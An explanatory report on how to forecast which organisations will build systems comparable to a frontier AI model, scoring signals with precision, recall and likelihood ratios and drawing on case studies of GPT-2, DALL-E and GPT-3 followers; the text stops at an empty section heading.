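# Signals predicting which organisations will replicate a frontier AI system

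## What counts as replication, and how a signal is scored

When one organisation builds a leading AI system, others usually build something similar within months or a few years. OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, published GPT-3, a language model that produces text by predicting what comes next, in May 2020. By December, DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had finished a better language model, Gopher, which it announced a year later. The gap is often longer. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that other developers commonly reproduce or improve on a newly announced result within one to two years, even when outsiders can use the original only over the internet.

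It is fairly safe to predict that some organisation will replicate a frontier AI system, but harder to predict which one. A laboratory may have announced a plan, published papers on the same method or bought the necessary chips, or it may have done nothing visible. The answer matters to governments, because rules for a dangerous capability depend on who will soon have it, and to companies deciding how much of their work to publish. Testing these predictions against past cases requires a rule for which organisations count as having replicated a system, and a measure of how well a signal identified them.

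### The basic terms

"Frontier AI" has no agreed definition, as *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) concludes after comparing those in use. Some definitions are based on risk. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, reserve the term for broadly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Some governments use a computing threshold. The companies' commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul refer to general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Relative performance is the useful measure for studying who catches up, so in this report a frontier AI system is one that performs at or near the best of its kind when it appears. The original developer is the organisation that built the system first. A follower is an organisation that later builds a comparable system itself, whether or not it meant to copy.

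A trained model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run it. Some developers let anyone download the weights. Others keep them private and offer access through an API, which lets customers send requests over the internet and receive the model's output without getting the weights.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), that a developer spends on arriving at those weights. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) gives the approximate rule

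C ~ D · P · T

where C is the compute, D the amount of training data, P the size of the model (usually its number of parameters, which are mostly weights) and T a factor of modest size for the number of passes over the data and other details. Doubling both the model and the data therefore roughly quadruples the compute. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, took an estimated 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

Developers accept such costs because of scaling laws, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as systematic relationships between a model's size, data or compute and its performance. In the simplest form, performance rises as a fixed power of compute. A developer that trusts the relationship can estimate how well a larger model will perform before paying for it, and once the relationship is published, its rivals can do the same.

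Distillation is a cheaper way to get close to a leading model. A developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that distillation cannot by itself advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher, but that it can speed up the spread of capabilities, even from models whose weights are closed. Some researchers have distilled models with as few as 1,000 examples. Restricting access to an API is therefore a partial barrier at best, and a weaker one if the API returns the model's reasoning or word-by-word probabilities along with the answer, as *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) explains.

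### Four routes by which a model spreads

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* is the most detailed attempt to classify how followers obtain their models. It reports case studies that Ben Cottier carried out in 2022 on GPT-3 and eight similar models. Cottier defines diffusion as the spread of the products of AI research (trained models, code, datasets and insights about methods) from one organisation to others, and he distinguishes four routes by which it happens.

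Open publication is the simplest route: the original developer, or someone with its permission, makes something public, such as a model, and others take it. This can give many people access to a model without making any of them a follower. For example, Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, in May 2022, and Rethink Priorities estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could obtain its weights on request. Having the weights would let them run a model of GPT-3's class but would not show that they could build one.

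Replication, in Cottier's strict sense, means that an organisation trains a new model from random starting weights, with an architecture identical to that of the existing model, and gets a performance that differs by no more than 2% on the same benchmarks. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models; the architecture is the model's internal layout.)

In incremental research, a developer makes a relatively small change to an existing method and produces a comparable or better result. Most of the early GPT-3-like models came from incremental research. Cottier counted nine such models before OPT-175B, and none of their developers had made the weights widely accessible.

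In multiple discovery, two organisations arrive at the same result independently, often from the same earlier work. This complicates the study of followers, because the second organisation to publish may not have been following the first. Cottier thought multiple discovery played little part in the case of GPT-3. He estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another organisation would have needed about six months to discover either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. At the lower end of that interval, GPT-3's publication would have had nearly no effect on when the next such model appeared.

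Theft and leaks are not among the four. Cottier excluded them because they did not seem to have mattered up to then. This was reasonable in 2022 but soon became outdated. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms.

### Replication, reproduction and who counts

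Under the 2% test, only a narrow range of methods counts as replication. Anderljung and colleagues use a looser term, "reproduction", for any case in which another actor produces a model that performs at least as well as an existing one, even if the architecture and data differ.

A replication is not always a reproduction, so the choice of definition can change which organisations count as having followed GPT-3. Meta's OPT-175B followed GPT-3's design and scored about 2% below it on average over 14 benchmarks, so it narrowly passes Cottier's test for replication. Read literally, the looser test for reproduction excludes it, because slightly worse performance is not "at least the same". DeepMind's Gopher beat GPT-3 on a wide range of benchmarks, which makes it a reproduction. It is not a replication, because DeepMind had not copied GPT-3's architecture, and a clear improvement would in any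 case exceed a limit of 2% in either direction.

The strict test is useful for checking whether outsiders can reproduce a result from its published description, but it misses too much to show who is catching up. Cottier knew of only two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3 in the two years after its publication, one by Meta and another by EleutherAI, an independent research collective, whose attempt fell short. A count of replications would therefore identify only Meta as a follower and leave out Google and DeepMind, the two laboratories best placed to overtake OpenAI. Cottier therefore treated the other models as evidence of who was capable of replication, even though nobody had built them for that purpose.

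The broader category is the comparable system, which reaches about the same performance or training compute as the original. The test for "about the same" depends on what outsiders can measure. Rethink Priorities counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text, used its whole network for every prediction and had taken at least 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly a third of GPT-3's training compute. Outsiders can often estimate compute even when nobody has run the same benchmarks on both models. However, it is a crude proxy for ability, because a developer can waste any amount of it.

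Another option is to combine many benchmarks into one capability scale for all models, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year on that scale, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so a rival 0.55 units behind the leader is roughly a year behind. This is easier to interpret than a percentage on a particular exam. But several leading laboratories stood close together on the scale, so a small change in the cut-off can add or remove more than one follower.

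Distilled models are hard to classify under any of these tests. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University tried to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. They made their model, Alpaca, by taking the weights of Meta's LLaMA and training them further on sample answers from one of OpenAI's models. Anderljung and colleagues list it as a case of proliferation about three months after ChatGPT. Alpaca cannot be a replication, since its makers started from Meta's weights. Whether it was a reproduction depends on how close it came to ChatGPT, and a distilled model can resemble the original on the questions tested but fall well short on others. Such cases are also hard to forecast, because a group that needs only $600 and someone else's weights will not have shown any of the usual signs of a serious contender. It seems best to record separately how well a model performs and how much of it the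 developer trained from scratch before deciding whether to call the developer a follower.

### Signals from the original developer and signals from the candidates

A signal is a fact, visible before a comparable system appears, that makes one organisation more likely than another to build it. People also use the word more broadly for facts about the original release, such as whether the developer published the weights or only an API, how much the paper disclosed, and how much excitement the system caused. These facts are the same for every organisation. A detailed paper, for example, is available to every laboratory at once, so it can affect how many of them follow and how soon, but its existence alone does not indicate which ones will.

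To predict who will follow, an observer has to check whether each candidate laboratory has said it intends to build such a system, has published papers on the same method, and has both the chips and staff who have trained models of that size before. Chips deserve attention because, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes, compute makes up a large fraction of frontier laboratories' costs, and more of it lets researchers run more experiments. Rethink Priorities found that access to compute had been the main obstacle for would-be builders of GPT-3-like models, followed by expertise.

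Money and expertise can partly replace each other. Cottier estimated that an organisation with a total compute budget of about $2 million would have needed the talent and hardware of the top three to seven AI laboratories to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, it could have afforded failed runs and rented machines, and might have managed with around four people who had two years of relevant full-time experience between them. These figures are rough, with wide ranges, but they suggest that an observer who looks only at chips or only at staff will misjudge some candidates.

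The two groups of facts also interact, because the same paper helps a laboratory that lacks only the idea more than it helps one that lacks the computers. In Cottier's account, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3, but had not built one because they had not grasped how useful it would be. Publicity could prompt such laboratories to start, but it could do much less for a university department.

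*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) gives some evidence for looking at the candidate over the leader. This statistical study relates the ability of each new model to that of the developer's previous model and that of the best rival. Developers improved more in the capabilities where they lagged. But after controlling for the developer's own previous model, there was no evidence that developers facing a stronger rival released stronger successors. The data are observational, and they cover only developers that already had a model to improve on, so they have little bearing on newcomers.

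### Scoring a signal

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company releases a frontier system and an observer lists 40 laboratories that could conceivably match it. Ten of them had published a paper on the same method before the release. Three years later, 8 of the 40 have built a comparable system, including 5 of the 10 that had published.

| | Built a comparable system | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
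| Showed the signal | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Did not show it | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 8 | 32 | 40 |

Precision is the share of laboratories with the signal that went on to build, which here is 5 out of 10, or 50%. Recall is the share of builders that had shown the signal, which is 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. A signal can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, access to a large number of chips has high recall because nearly every builder will have had it, but many owners of chips never try to build, which lowers precision.

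A precision of 50% means little without the base rate, which is the share of all laboratories on the list that build such a system. Here the base rate is 8 out of 40, or 20%, so an observer who picked laboratories with the signal would be right 2.5 times as often as one who picked at random.

The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of the signal in a single number. It is the share of builders that showed the signal divided by the share of non-builders that showed it:

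(5/8) ÷ (5/32) = 0.625 ÷ 0.156 = 4

Builders were four times as likely as the others to have published such a paper. This ratio applies to odds, and the base rate of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4 (8 laboratories that built against 32 that did not). Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 4, or a 50% chance. For laboratories without such a paper, the ratio is (3/8) ÷ (27/32), about 0.44, which lowers the chance from 20% to 10%. This matches the 3 builders among the 30 laboratories that had not published one.

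The table in this example gives the 50% directly, but working with odds is useful in a new case with a different base rate. Suppose the next original developer withholds its methods, and the observer expects only 5% of laboratories to follow. The odds are 1 to 19. A ratio of 4 makes them 4 to 19, so a laboratory that shows the signal has a chance of about 17%. The calculation uses facts about the original release to set the base rate and facts about a candidate to set the ratio. It assumes that the signal is as informative in the new case as in the old, which is a strong assumption when publication habits change from year to year.

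The scores also depend on two choices that are easy to overlook, the definition of a follower and the list of candidates. If a strict test accepts only 2 of the 8 builders, both of them among the ten that published, precision drops to 20% and recall rises to 100%, although no laboratory has done anything differently. Adding 400 small university groups that neither published nor built doesn't change precision or recall, but it raises the likelihood ratio from 4 to 54. The signal is no better at telling serious laboratories apart; the ratio rises because it now also reflects the difference between those laboratories and groups that nobody would have suspected. An observer should therefore fix the list before looking at the results. Because the numbers are small, a single reclassification also matters. If one of the five successes turns out not to be comparable, the ratio falls from 4 to about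 3.1.

Signals are also scored on lead time, the period from the day a signal becomes public to the day the follower finishes its system. The completion date is often hidden because developers may hold a finished model for months before revealing it, a delay known as publication lag. DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021, nineteen months after GPT-3, but the document accompanying the model dates it to December 2020, seven months after GPT-3. A signal from DeepMind in June 2021 would have seemed to give six months' warning, though the model was already six months old.

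## GPT-2 and DALL-E, which small groups could afford to copy

OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on 14 February 2019. The language model could continue a piece of writing for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, but at first published only the smallest, along with a paper and some of the code. It released the other three over the next nine months.

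Many people tried to build their own version in the meantime, and their attempts are well documented. The fullest account is Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* (2022), an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, including several who had built models like GPT-2.

### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI feared that people would use the larger GPT-2 models to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. According to OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), larger models tend to write more coherently, so the company released the smallest first. It used the time between releases to look for misuse and to let four research partners study the larger models.

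| Month in 2019 | Size of the model released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI also withheld part of the training code and said little about how it had cleaned its training text, which came from web pages linked on Reddit. These gaps were not hard to fill. Connor Leahy, a student who tried to copy the model, told Shevlane that the published code was "basically 80% of what you need", and anyone could collect similar text from the web. The main obstacle was computing power, which Shevlane priced at $25,000 to $50,000 from a cloud provider.

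At that price, very many groups and individuals could have followed. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could probably reproduce the results within a month or two, but he did not predict who would.

By November OpenAI had found little sign of misuse. It also reported that readers gave text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next size down. An OpenAI staff member admitted to Shevlane that the number of similar models that already existed had contributed to the decision to release the largest one.

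### Who reproduced GPT-2

The usual score for such a model is its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts real text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of words in the test (strictly, words and word fragments), and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th word, given the words before it. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20.

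In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. Nobody would have listed him as a likely candidate to replicate the model. In his technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he explained that he had taught himself machine learning and had never used this type of model or the chips he trained it on. The work took him about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google gave him the rest of the computing power, which he valued at about $43,000.

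His model turned out to be much worse than he had believed. He had let training text mix with the test text, which makes scores look better than they are. OpenAI helped him to evaluate the model properly, and he published the corrected perplexities in an *Addendum*:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy thought his model generated worse text than even the smallest GPT-2. He decided not to release it, mainly because a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that works on AI safety, persuaded him that releasing it would undermine an early attempt at caution. Yet in November, a report by Solaiman and colleagues described him as having replicated GPT-2. Anyone relying on that report alone would record his failed attempt as a success.

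Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, got much closer. On 22 August 2019 they published a 1.5-billion-parameter model that anyone could download. *OpenGPT-2*, the announcement they wrote with colleagues, put the cost of one training run at about $50,000 and reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Shevlane compared the figures and found the students' model generally a little worse than the largest GPT-2 but better than the 774-million-parameter version. That makes it a comparable system, though perhaps not a replication under a strict 2% limit.

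The whole project used far more than $50,000 worth of computing. Google provided about $500,000 worth for free, but Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of it was wasted, because the pair trained ten models and the first was the best. He thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could train one for under $10,000.

The students may have given one public signal. They had built an open imitation of OpenAI's dataset to train their model, and a note in their post implies that a version of it was public before OpenAI released samples of its own data in May. If so, an observer had about three months' warning before the announcement. The students had also emailed the GPT-2 team with technical questions and received no answer, but only OpenAI could have noticed those emails.

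**NVIDIA**, the chip maker, published Megatron in August 2019. At 8.3 billion parameters, it was more than five times the size of GPT-2. NVIDIA kept the weights but released the code, which other developers later used to build larger models. Cloud prices say little about the cost of this training run because NVIDIA used its own chips. Much of its research aims to increase demand for those chips, and GPT-2 was at first far easier to train on Google's chips. An observer could therefore have predicted from NVIDIA's commercial interest and hardware that it would replicate GPT-2, without waiting for an announcement.

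### Would a list of known laboratories have worked?

Several other groups built models of this size. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, announced Grover in late May, less than two months after starting work. Its design was similar to GPT-2's, but they trained it to write news articles. A team from Facebook and Harvard trained a large model to study how to detect machine-written text. The software company Salesforce released CTRL, which lets the user choose the style and subject of the text.

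In the following list, a comparable system is one with at least 1.4 billion parameters. The list excludes Leahy, whose model was large enough but performed too poorly.

| Developer | Announced in 2019 | Largest model | When outsiders could download it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and Allen Institute (Grover) | May | about 1.5 billion | September |
| Facebook and Harvard | June | 1.4 billion | not released |
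| Gokaslan and Cohen | August | 1.5 billion | August |
| NVIDIA (Megatron) | August | 8.3 billion | not released |
| Salesforce (CTRL) | September | 1.6 billion | September |

An observer listing the established industrial and academic groups in language research in February 2019 would probably have named four of these five developers, a recall of 80%. The list would also have included Google and Microsoft, which both announced larger language models early in 2020. This list is a reconstruction, since none is known from the time, and hindsight makes it easy to include Salesforce. Even so, the established laboratories did follow GPT-2, although it was cheap enough for students to copy.

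The list of well-known laboratories was a fair guide to who would build the model but a poor one to who would release it. It omitted Gokaslan and Cohen, who mattered most to OpenAI's plan because they were the first to let anyone download a model roughly equal to the largest GPT-2. Some of the better-known groups held theirs back. Hugging Face, an AI company that had trained its own version soon after February, promised not to release a larger model before OpenAI did. Shevlane argues that companies could enforce such restraint because they review papers before publication and employ lawyers and public relations staff. Universities have much less control over what their researchers publish.

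Free computing power was another possible signal. Leahy, Gokaslan and Cohen, the Grover team and Salesforce all trained their models on Google's cloud service. Google wanted people to publish work done on its own chips, which compete with NVIDIA's, and ran a programme that gave researchers free access to them. Someone who knew which groups had this access would have found both student projects, which a list based on reputation would have missed. But the signal's precision was probably low, since most people who receive free computing use it for something else, and Leahy did not have to describe his project when he first applied.

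### Groups that told only OpenAI

On 20 August 2019, two days before the Brown students published, OpenAI said that since February it had "spoken with more than five groups who have replicated GPT‑2", but it did not name them. In a footnote, it said that such conversations were difficult because they involved proprietary systems, and that it was often unclear whom to approach at another organisation.

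OpenAI's figure of "more than five" cannot be checked from public sources. By that date at least six groups had publicly described models of the GPT-2 type: Hugging Face, the Grover team, the Facebook and Harvard team, NVIDIA, Leahy, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that had released only a small version of its model. The groups OpenAI counted might all be among these six, or none might be. It is also unclear what OpenAI meant by "replicated". It later used the word for Leahy, whose model had failed, and in November Solaiman and colleagues wrote more cautiously of contact with researchers who had created "similar" models. OpenAI was also using the figure to argue that laboratories could coordinate, and that argument looks stronger if many groups had the model and chose not to release it.

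It still seems likely that some unpublished copies existed. Hugging Face had models it did not release, and companies had little reason to announce a copy they did not intend to publish. This is a serious problem for anyone scoring signals from public evidence. Four of the five developers in the table above were on the hypothetical list. Suppose OpenAI had spoken with six more groups that are not publicly known. The list's recall could then be anywhere from 36% (4 of 11 followers), if none of the six were established laboratories, to 91% (10 of 11), if all were, and there is no way to tell from the public record which is nearer the truth.

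Unannounced replications also distort precision, because a laboratory that showed a signal and built the model without saying so will be recorded as a false alarm. It is safest to mark laboratories with no known model as "no system known", instead of assuming that they did not build one, and to enter a report of unnamed groups, like OpenAI's, as a range of possible extra cases.

Private notice from replicators would have reached OpenAI too late to help it forecast who would copy GPT-2, because OpenAI described the groups it talked to as having already replicated the model. The most important cases did not come to its attention this way. Leahy emailed OpenAI only when he published his post, the Grover team did not contact the company before its first release, and Salesforce did not approach OpenAI's policy team. The Brown students did write, but to the wrong people. Solaiman and colleagues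 conceded that OpenAI had been "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts".

### DALL-E and the image generators

In January 2021 OpenAI announced DALL-E, which produces pictures from written descriptions. It was a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, trained on pairs of images and captions. A much better system, DALL-E 2, followed in April 2022. OpenAI did not publish the weights of either one. Other developers built similar systems, four of which became well known.

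DALL-E mini came first, in July 2021. Boris Dayma, a machine-learning engineer, and a few collaborators built it at a community event organised by Hugging Face and Google, again using Google's chips. The group would not have appeared on any list of leading laboratories. Their model was much smaller than DALL-E and its pictures were far cruder, so it does not count as a comparable system, but like Leahy's project, it shows who was willing to attempt a replication.

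Google announced Imagen in May 2022, only weeks after DALL-E 2. It was an obvious candidate to build such a system because it had the chips, the staff and a long record of publications on both language and images. Given the short interval, Google must have been working on Imagen before DALL-E 2 appeared, so DALL-E 2 can have done little to prompt it, although the first DALL-E might have. Google withheld the code and offered no public demonstration because it was concerned about misuse.

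Midjourney, a small independent company, opened its image generator to the public in July 2022. It had published no papers on its method, so someone following the technical literature would have missed it.

Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, is harder to judge because several organisations contributed to it. Researchers at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and the company Runway had published the underlying method in December 2021, four months before DALL-E 2. LAION, a non-profit, had assembled a very large open collection of captioned images. Stability AI, then an obscure start-up, supplied the computing power and released the result. An observer who followed papers could have identified the Munich researchers but would have doubted that a university group could pay for the training, while one who followed computing budgets would have needed to know about Stability AI. The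 signals were public but spread across organisations, so a table with one row per laboratory would not have combined them.

If Imagen, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion count as comparable to DALL-E 2, a list of known laboratories would have included one of the three developers, or two if it had listed the Munich group. Comparability is a looser judgement here than for language models. No single benchmark settled it, so it rests mostly on how good the pictures looked to users.

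Stability AI planned to release Stable Diffusion gradually, first letting people use it on the company's servers and later publishing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared. As with OPT-175B, people who obtained the weights became users of the model, not followers.

### How much cheaper was Stable Diffusion?

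Cottier suggested that low cost helped to explain why image generators spread so fast. Stable Diffusion took an estimated 5 × 10²² FLOP to train, against 3.14 × 10²³ for GPT-3:

(3.14 × 10²³) ÷ (5 × 10²²) ≈ 6

Its developers also used a newer NVIDIA chip, the A100, where OpenAI had used the V100. Cottier estimated that the A100 was up to six times as efficient, at a similar rental price. Multiplying the two factors gives

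6 × 6 = 36

so Stable Diffusion would have been roughly 36 times cheaper to train than GPT-3.

Cottier offered this as a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it is probably too high. The sixfold gain in efficiency comes from multiplying two advantages of the A100 over the V100, which are 2.5 times the peak speed (312 against 125 trillion operations a second) and up to 2.5 times the memory (80 against 32 gigabytes). The extra memory helps most when a model is too large for one chip and developers have to split it among many, as with GPT-3, but it does not by itself make each operation cheaper. Speed alone gives a saving of 6.3 × 2.5, or about 16 times. Price estimates that a reader quoted in reply to Cottier, about $5 million for GPT-3 and $300,000 for Stable Diffusion, give a similar ratio of 17.

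Anyone copying GPT-3 in 2022 could also use the newer chips, so even the factor of 16 is the wrong comparison for predicting followers. Cottier estimated that Meta spent about $1.7 million on the final training run of OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, roughly six times the $300,000 quoted for Stable Diffusion. The cost difference between the two groups of followers was therefore much smaller than the factor of 36 suggests, though it still mattered to a start-up or a university.

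### Does low cost make followers harder to predict?

The cheaper a system is to build, the less a list of known laboratories probably helps to predict who will build it. The three systems allow a rough test of this, because the cost of one training run for a follower rose about sixfold at each step, from $50,000 for GPT-2 to $300,000 for Stable Diffusion and $1.7 million for OPT-175B.

Computing cost predicts fairly well who can copy a model at the low and high ends of the cost range. Two students matched GPT-2 using borrowed computing power. Every group that Cottier found had built a model like GPT-3 needed roughly $1 million to $10 million for computing, and EleutherAI's volunteers fell short mainly because they could not get enough chips.

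Cost is a weaker guide to the difference between GPT-2 and DALL-E 2. GPT-2 was the cheapest of the three systems, yet a list of established laboratories would have included about four of its five known followers, compared with only one or two of the three for DALL-E 2. With numbers this small, one more follower on either side could reverse the order, but it is also plausible that the difference arose because groups need a reason to copy a system as well as the money. Image generators appealed to the general public, so a new company could hope to earn back several hundred thousand dollars. A copy of GPT-2 had less obvious commercial value in 2019, and most of the groups that built one already had a research interest in language models.

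Low cost reduces the list's recall, because newcomers build systems alongside the laboratories that were always likely to follow. Precision need not fall, because low cost does not make a well-known laboratory any less likely to build a system. The price a small group actually faces depends on sponsors and on the code that others have already published. Gokaslan and Cohen used computing worth half a million dollars and paid for none of it. They adapted Grover's code, which had been public for only three months, and kept most of its settings.

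A list of likely candidates also goes out of date as prices fall. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how the programmer Andrej Karpathy trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2 on a single eight-chip server. That model has less than a tenth of the parameters of the one Leahy and the Brown students were after, so $20 would not pay for repeating their work. But such projects needed a sponsor in 2019, and a list that was reasonable then would have left out almost everyone who could afford one by 2024.

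## Who matched GPT-3, and what they had said beforehand

GPT-3 was far more expensive to copy than GPT-2 or the image generators. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent about $12 million on computing for the final training run (90% confidence interval $5 million to $33 million) and about $49 million in all, including failed runs and preliminary experiments. Two students with free chips could not train a model on that scale, so an observer in 2020 had fewer plausible candidates to consider than for GPT-2.

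Cottier searched for models announced up to 1 September 2022 and found 12, besides GPT-3, that met his test for a GPT-3-like model. The table below lists them in rough order of completion, followed by two well-known models that did not meet the test. The last column gives the date, if any, when the developer first said publicly that it meant to build such a model.

| Model | Developer | Finished | Made public | Plan stated beforehand |
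|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | None known |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | about May 2021 | May 2021 | October 2020 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | about June 2021 | August 2021 | None known |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | about July 2021 | October 2021 | None known |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | about July 2021 | October 2021 | None known |
| LaMDA-PT | Google | by September 2021 | September 2021 | None known |
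| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, with Peng Cheng Laboratory | about September 2021 | December 2021 | None known |
| PaLM | Google | about November 2021 | April 2022 | None known |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | None known |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | by March 2022 | March 2022 | None known |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | July 2022 | Spring 2021 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, with Zhipu.AI | by August 2022 | August 2022 | None known |
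| PanGu-alpha (fell short) | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory and partners | about October 2020 | April 2021 | None known |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (fell short) | EleutherAI | January 2022 | February 2022 | 2020 |

Many of the completion dates are Cottier's estimates. Developers listed as "none known" may still have disclosed their plans beforehand, especially the Chinese developers, whose plans may have appeared only in the local press.

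Nearly all the followers did incremental research, changing the size, the language or the training method. They announced their models after finishing them, sometimes many months later. Only Naver and BigScience had announced their plans early.

### Which models were really comparable?

The 12 models vary a good deal in quality. Cottier judged Gopher, Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM better than GPT-3, Jurassic-1-Jumbo about as good, and LaMDA-PT probably worse. Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan work mainly in Chinese and HyperCLOVA in Korean, so nobody could simply give them GPT-3's English tests. For these models Cottier relied mostly on training compute. In the rule for estimating it, the extra factor is about 6 for this kind of network:

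C ≈ 6 · N · D

with N the number of parameters and D the training data, counted in tokens (words and word fragments).

PanGu-alpha fell short because it was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, against GPT-3's 300 billion, although its 207 billion parameters exceeded GPT-3's 175 billion. The formula gives a training compute of 5 × 10²² FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-3's total and half of Cottier's minimum. Companies usually advertised the number of parameters, which by itself is weak evidence of whether a model matches GPT-3.

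It is less clear whether HyperCLOVA matched GPT-3. It had 204 billion parameters, and Naver reported preparing 560 billion tokens of Korean text. If the model was trained on all of them once, its training took nearly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's. One public database lists only 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, which would mean it was trained on about 44 billion tokens. Cottier favoured a figure near the higher one, but he was only 50% confident that HyperCLOVA was at least as powerful as GPT-3.

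### EleutherAI and Meta, which set out to copy GPT-3

Cottier looked for other explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3 and asked Connor Leahy, who had co-founded EleutherAI after his attempt to copy GPT-2 failed. Leahy knew of two more. Sber, a Russian bank, had trained a 13-billion-parameter model based on GPT-3's design, and someone in Japan, probably working alone, had trained one with 6.8 billion parameters. Both models were much too small to match GPT-3, so the remaining explicit attempts are those by EleutherAI and Meta.

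EleutherAI formed in 2020 and openly stated that its goal was to replicate GPT-3. Its volunteers trained several models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, then one of 6 billion, and finally GPT-NeoX-20B, which they released in February 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B performed significantly worse than GPT-3, and the group did not train a larger model to get closer to GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

The usual explanation for why EleutherAI did not replicate GPT-3 is that it lacked chips. EleutherAI spent nothing of its own on computing. Google's free-access programme, which had also supplied the GPT-2 copiers, could not provide enough for a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave, which was then starting its cloud business, later let the group use its chips for free. According to Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), CoreWeave wanted to test its hardware and learn what people needed to train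 large language models on it. The project still had only about 10²³ FLOP available, a third of what GPT-3's final training run took. Sid Black, who contributed the most to the project, told Cottier that the team was shorter of computing than of talent. Cottier thought it 65% likely that EleutherAI would have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022 if it had had enough chips.

The other explanation is that some members no longer wanted to finish, because a freely available model as strong as GPT-3 might have sped up a race between AI laboratories. The group did publish the weights of its 20-billion-parameter model, so any reluctance had limits, although that model gave the leading laboratories little they did not already have. Both explanations could be true, since people who doubt a project will probably look less hard for funding. The evidence for the chip shortage is more direct, because it doesn't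 depend on people's motives, and outsiders could have spotted the shortage at the time much more easily than a change of heart among volunteers.

EleutherAI nearly counted as a follower. Estimates of the training compute for GPT-NeoX-20B range from 5 × 10²² to 9.3 × 10²² FLOP. The higher figure is only 7% below Cottier's minimum, and such estimates are often wrong by a factor of up to two. The model's weaker performance is a better reason to exclude it than its compute.

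Meta does not appear to have said anything about OPT-175B before publishing it in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days to produce the model, including 33 days of training. It ended in January 2022, so it must have begun in about October or November 2021. Even an announcement on the first day would not have helped much, because it would have come less than three months before the model was finished. Meta published the model about four months after finishing it.

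OPT-175B was much cheaper than the original:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trials | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Meta's newer A100 chips, with 2.5 times the peak speed of OpenAI's V100s, explain much of the sevenfold difference in the cost of the final run. Meta also reported using 47% of its chips' peak speed, while the figure for GPT-3 was 21%. Multiplying the two advantages gives

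2.5 × (47 ÷ 21) ≈ 5.6

which accounts for most of the gap, although laboratories may not all measure that percentage in the same way.

Cottier later concluded that OPT-175B, which had only just passed his 2% test, was clearly weaker than GPT-3. If OPT-175B does not count, nobody replicated GPT-3 in the strict sense in the first two years.

### Naver and BigScience, which announced their plans

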